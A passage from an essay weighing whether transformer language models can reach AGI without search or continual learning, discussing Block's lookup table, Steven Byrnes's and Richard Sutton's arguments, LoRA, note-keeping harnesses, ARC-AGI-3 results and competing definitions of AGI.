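Such a table could never exist, though. If the other person has ten sensible choices for each word, a table with one entry for every atom in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, would cover only 80 words of what they say.

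Block's machine doesn't need to search when someone asks it a question, because its programmers did the searching beforehand. In 1981, nobody could have put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis into the table without first finding one. The programmers could have avoided a long chain of reasoning by listing every possible text and having a program pick out the valid proofs, but there would have been far too many texts to check. The argument for recurrence therefore fails if it means that the machine must search when asked, but it looks much stronger if it means only that somebody or something must have searched at some point.

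### A network that has read every discovery

A trained network is similar to Block's table but practical, since it stores what it has seen in compressed form and can also answer new questions. Suppose someone asks a network trained on everything people had written by 1820 for the next great advance in geometry, and the network has to answer in one pass.

This network would already be the product of a very long loop. Each training update depends on the errors that remain after the previous one, so the updates have to happen in order. A modern model trained on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million goes through a million updates. If it has 100 layers, each update takes 100 layer steps forwards and 100 backwards, so the whole chain is 200 million steps long. That is 200 times the length of the longest possible chain when the same network generates 10,000 tokens.

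But training searches for weights that predict existing text. The network can learn theorems, methods of proof and which ideas mathematicians consider promising. Training doesn't reward it for working out whether geometry is consistent without Euclid's fifth axiom. The record up to 1820 also presents Saccheri's strange theorems as false, so a network that predicts this record well has learned to reject them.

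When a discovery joins two familiar ideas, as Harvey's description of the heart as a pump did, training may already have supplied nearly everything needed, and a model could make the connection in one pass. Non-Euclidean geometry also required mathematicians to derive theorem after theorem and change their minds about what the theorems meant. Training can replace that process only if it includes attempts at the problem itself, as AlphaProof's did when it practised on variations of olympiad problems.

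*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* gives a reason this work is hard to skip. It is fairly easy to see what happens if you differentiate both sides of an equation, but much harder to look at a theorem and immediately name the first step of its proof. A network can learn to name that step, but the essay suggests that it probably has to learn from the results of many earlier attempts that ran forwards. The chess networks likewise learned from a search program's moves.

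### Learning on the job

People also learn while they work on a problem. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Continual learning is another kind of loop, in which what a system learns changes how it later thinks. Most language models lack it because their weights stay fixed after training.

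Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end, although people often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* in favour of making them bigger. The essay argued that search and learning, general methods that improve with more computation, beat methods that build in human knowledge. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton* (2025), summarises his position as follows: these models can't learn on the job, so AI will need a new architecture however far companies scale the current one. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that Sutton showed a video of a baby exploring its toys to illustrate how people gain new knowledge from experience rather than from a fixed stock of text.

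Sutton's example of the baby shows how people learn, but like the argument from human creators, it doesn't show that machines must work the same way. Language models also now learn from their own attempts during reinforcement learning, which partly answers his objection, though that learning normally stops when the company releases the model.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has made the most specific argument that written notes can't fill the gap. In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, he doubted that a model could use text in front of it to get more than a couple of steps beyond the concepts in its training data. One example in his later *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) is a network that learns an Atari game over a million iterations, changing its weights as it goes. A second network trained to imitate the first would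 have to reproduce the effect of all those changes with its own weights fixed.

In the discussion below *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks and a scratchpad. He predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The model would have to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. It would have to rebuild this understanding on every pass using only its layers, and its own notes would be as obscure to it as the textbooks. A person might need months with the same books, but her brain would change as she read, so she would later understand both the books and her notes.

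One commenter replied that when a model writes, results from its last layers return to its first layers. Training could teach a model to write explanations suited to its early layers, and to try another when one doesn't help. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this.

The dispute is about how much a model's written notes can replace understanding. If a model has written that the determinant of a matrix is 6 and the next step needs only that number, it can continue without knowing what a determinant is, but the number won't help it decide whether determinants matter in a new problem. Byrnes says that nobody has run his experiment. The long proofs that AI systems have found since his post are some evidence against his view, because a model had to build on intermediate results that weren't in its training data. But the models may have built those results from familiar concepts.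 In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI also switched to a further trained model partway through, so the weights changed during the project.

### A month of notes

Experiments on shorter tasks show that keeping a written record can greatly improve a model's performance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and summarised older material. Astra's 62.7% came from a harness that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The model has to work out each game's rules as it plays, so some learning during use is possible without changing the weights. But a new science can't be written down in a few lines the way the state of one of these games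 can.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models' condition to amnesia, because nothing they learn in a conversation changes their weights. But the post points out that they can read hundreds of pages at once, which is enough for the notes from a month-long project, since ten pages a day for 20 working days makes 200 pages. It is harder to write notes that are still useful weeks later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to do this by scoring how well their notes help on later tasks, both similar and dissimilar, and penalising length. Its author hadn't tested the idea.

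The alternative is to change the weights a little. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, the addition needs only 320,000. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed to work that the company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and produces such an addition at once, without thousands of training steps. Byrnes replied that this didn't meet his definition of real continual learning, which requires a system to keep getting more competent the longer it runs.

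Changing weights also has a drawback that notes don't, because training on new material can overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, by Chan, describes tests of whether a model can direct its weight updates better by learning from the text in its context. If it can, notes and weight changes may work best together, as they do in people.

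### Who has changed their mind

Prominent researchers disagree about how serious a problem the lack of continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel considers it a major bottleneck and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

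Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist while it became known for building ever larger models. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he now regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. Byrnes has narrowed the conclusion of his old essay. In his 2026 post, he says the argument doesn't imply that language models can't reach superintelligence, but he still thinks real understanding has to be in the weights.

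After OpenAI published its higher score for GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet changed his position on a smaller matter. He accepted that a fair test may use general settings that retain a model's reasoning, as long as they weren't made for the benchmark and every customer can use them. LeCun hasn't softened his position, and calls the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

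### What the definition of AGI can settle

Some definitions nearly decide the question. Chollet defines AGI as the efficiency of acquiring new skills, according to Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*. Block's table fails this test however many answers it holds, because it never acquires a skill. LeCun rejects the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised, but he similarly defines intelligence as the ability to solve new problems with little or no training. Under either definition, a system has to do something new when it is used, though it might not need many steps.

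OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, so whether a machine must work the way people do to get there is a question for evidence. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that Astra's puzzle scores don't show whether it meets this standard, and that OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. Marcus disputes the claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that Astra is AGI, and expects it to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world.

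Much professional work applies known methods to familiar cases. An accountant preparing an ordinary tax return doesn't have to search through many ideas, and a short chain of thought may be enough. The commenter who disagreed with Byrnes thinks this could be true even of automating AI research, because many improvements within reach need very little new understanding. A machine could therefore be very valuable to employers even if it couldn't found a new science.

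Ordinary work may need a lot of learning even where it needs little search. A programmer who joins a company can spend months getting to know its private codebase. Byrnes thinks language models are likely to fail on such codebases, which are full of complications that aren't on the internet. Leaving original discoveries out of the definition of AGI makes premise 5 false, but a machine that does this programmer's job still has to use what it learned months earlier.
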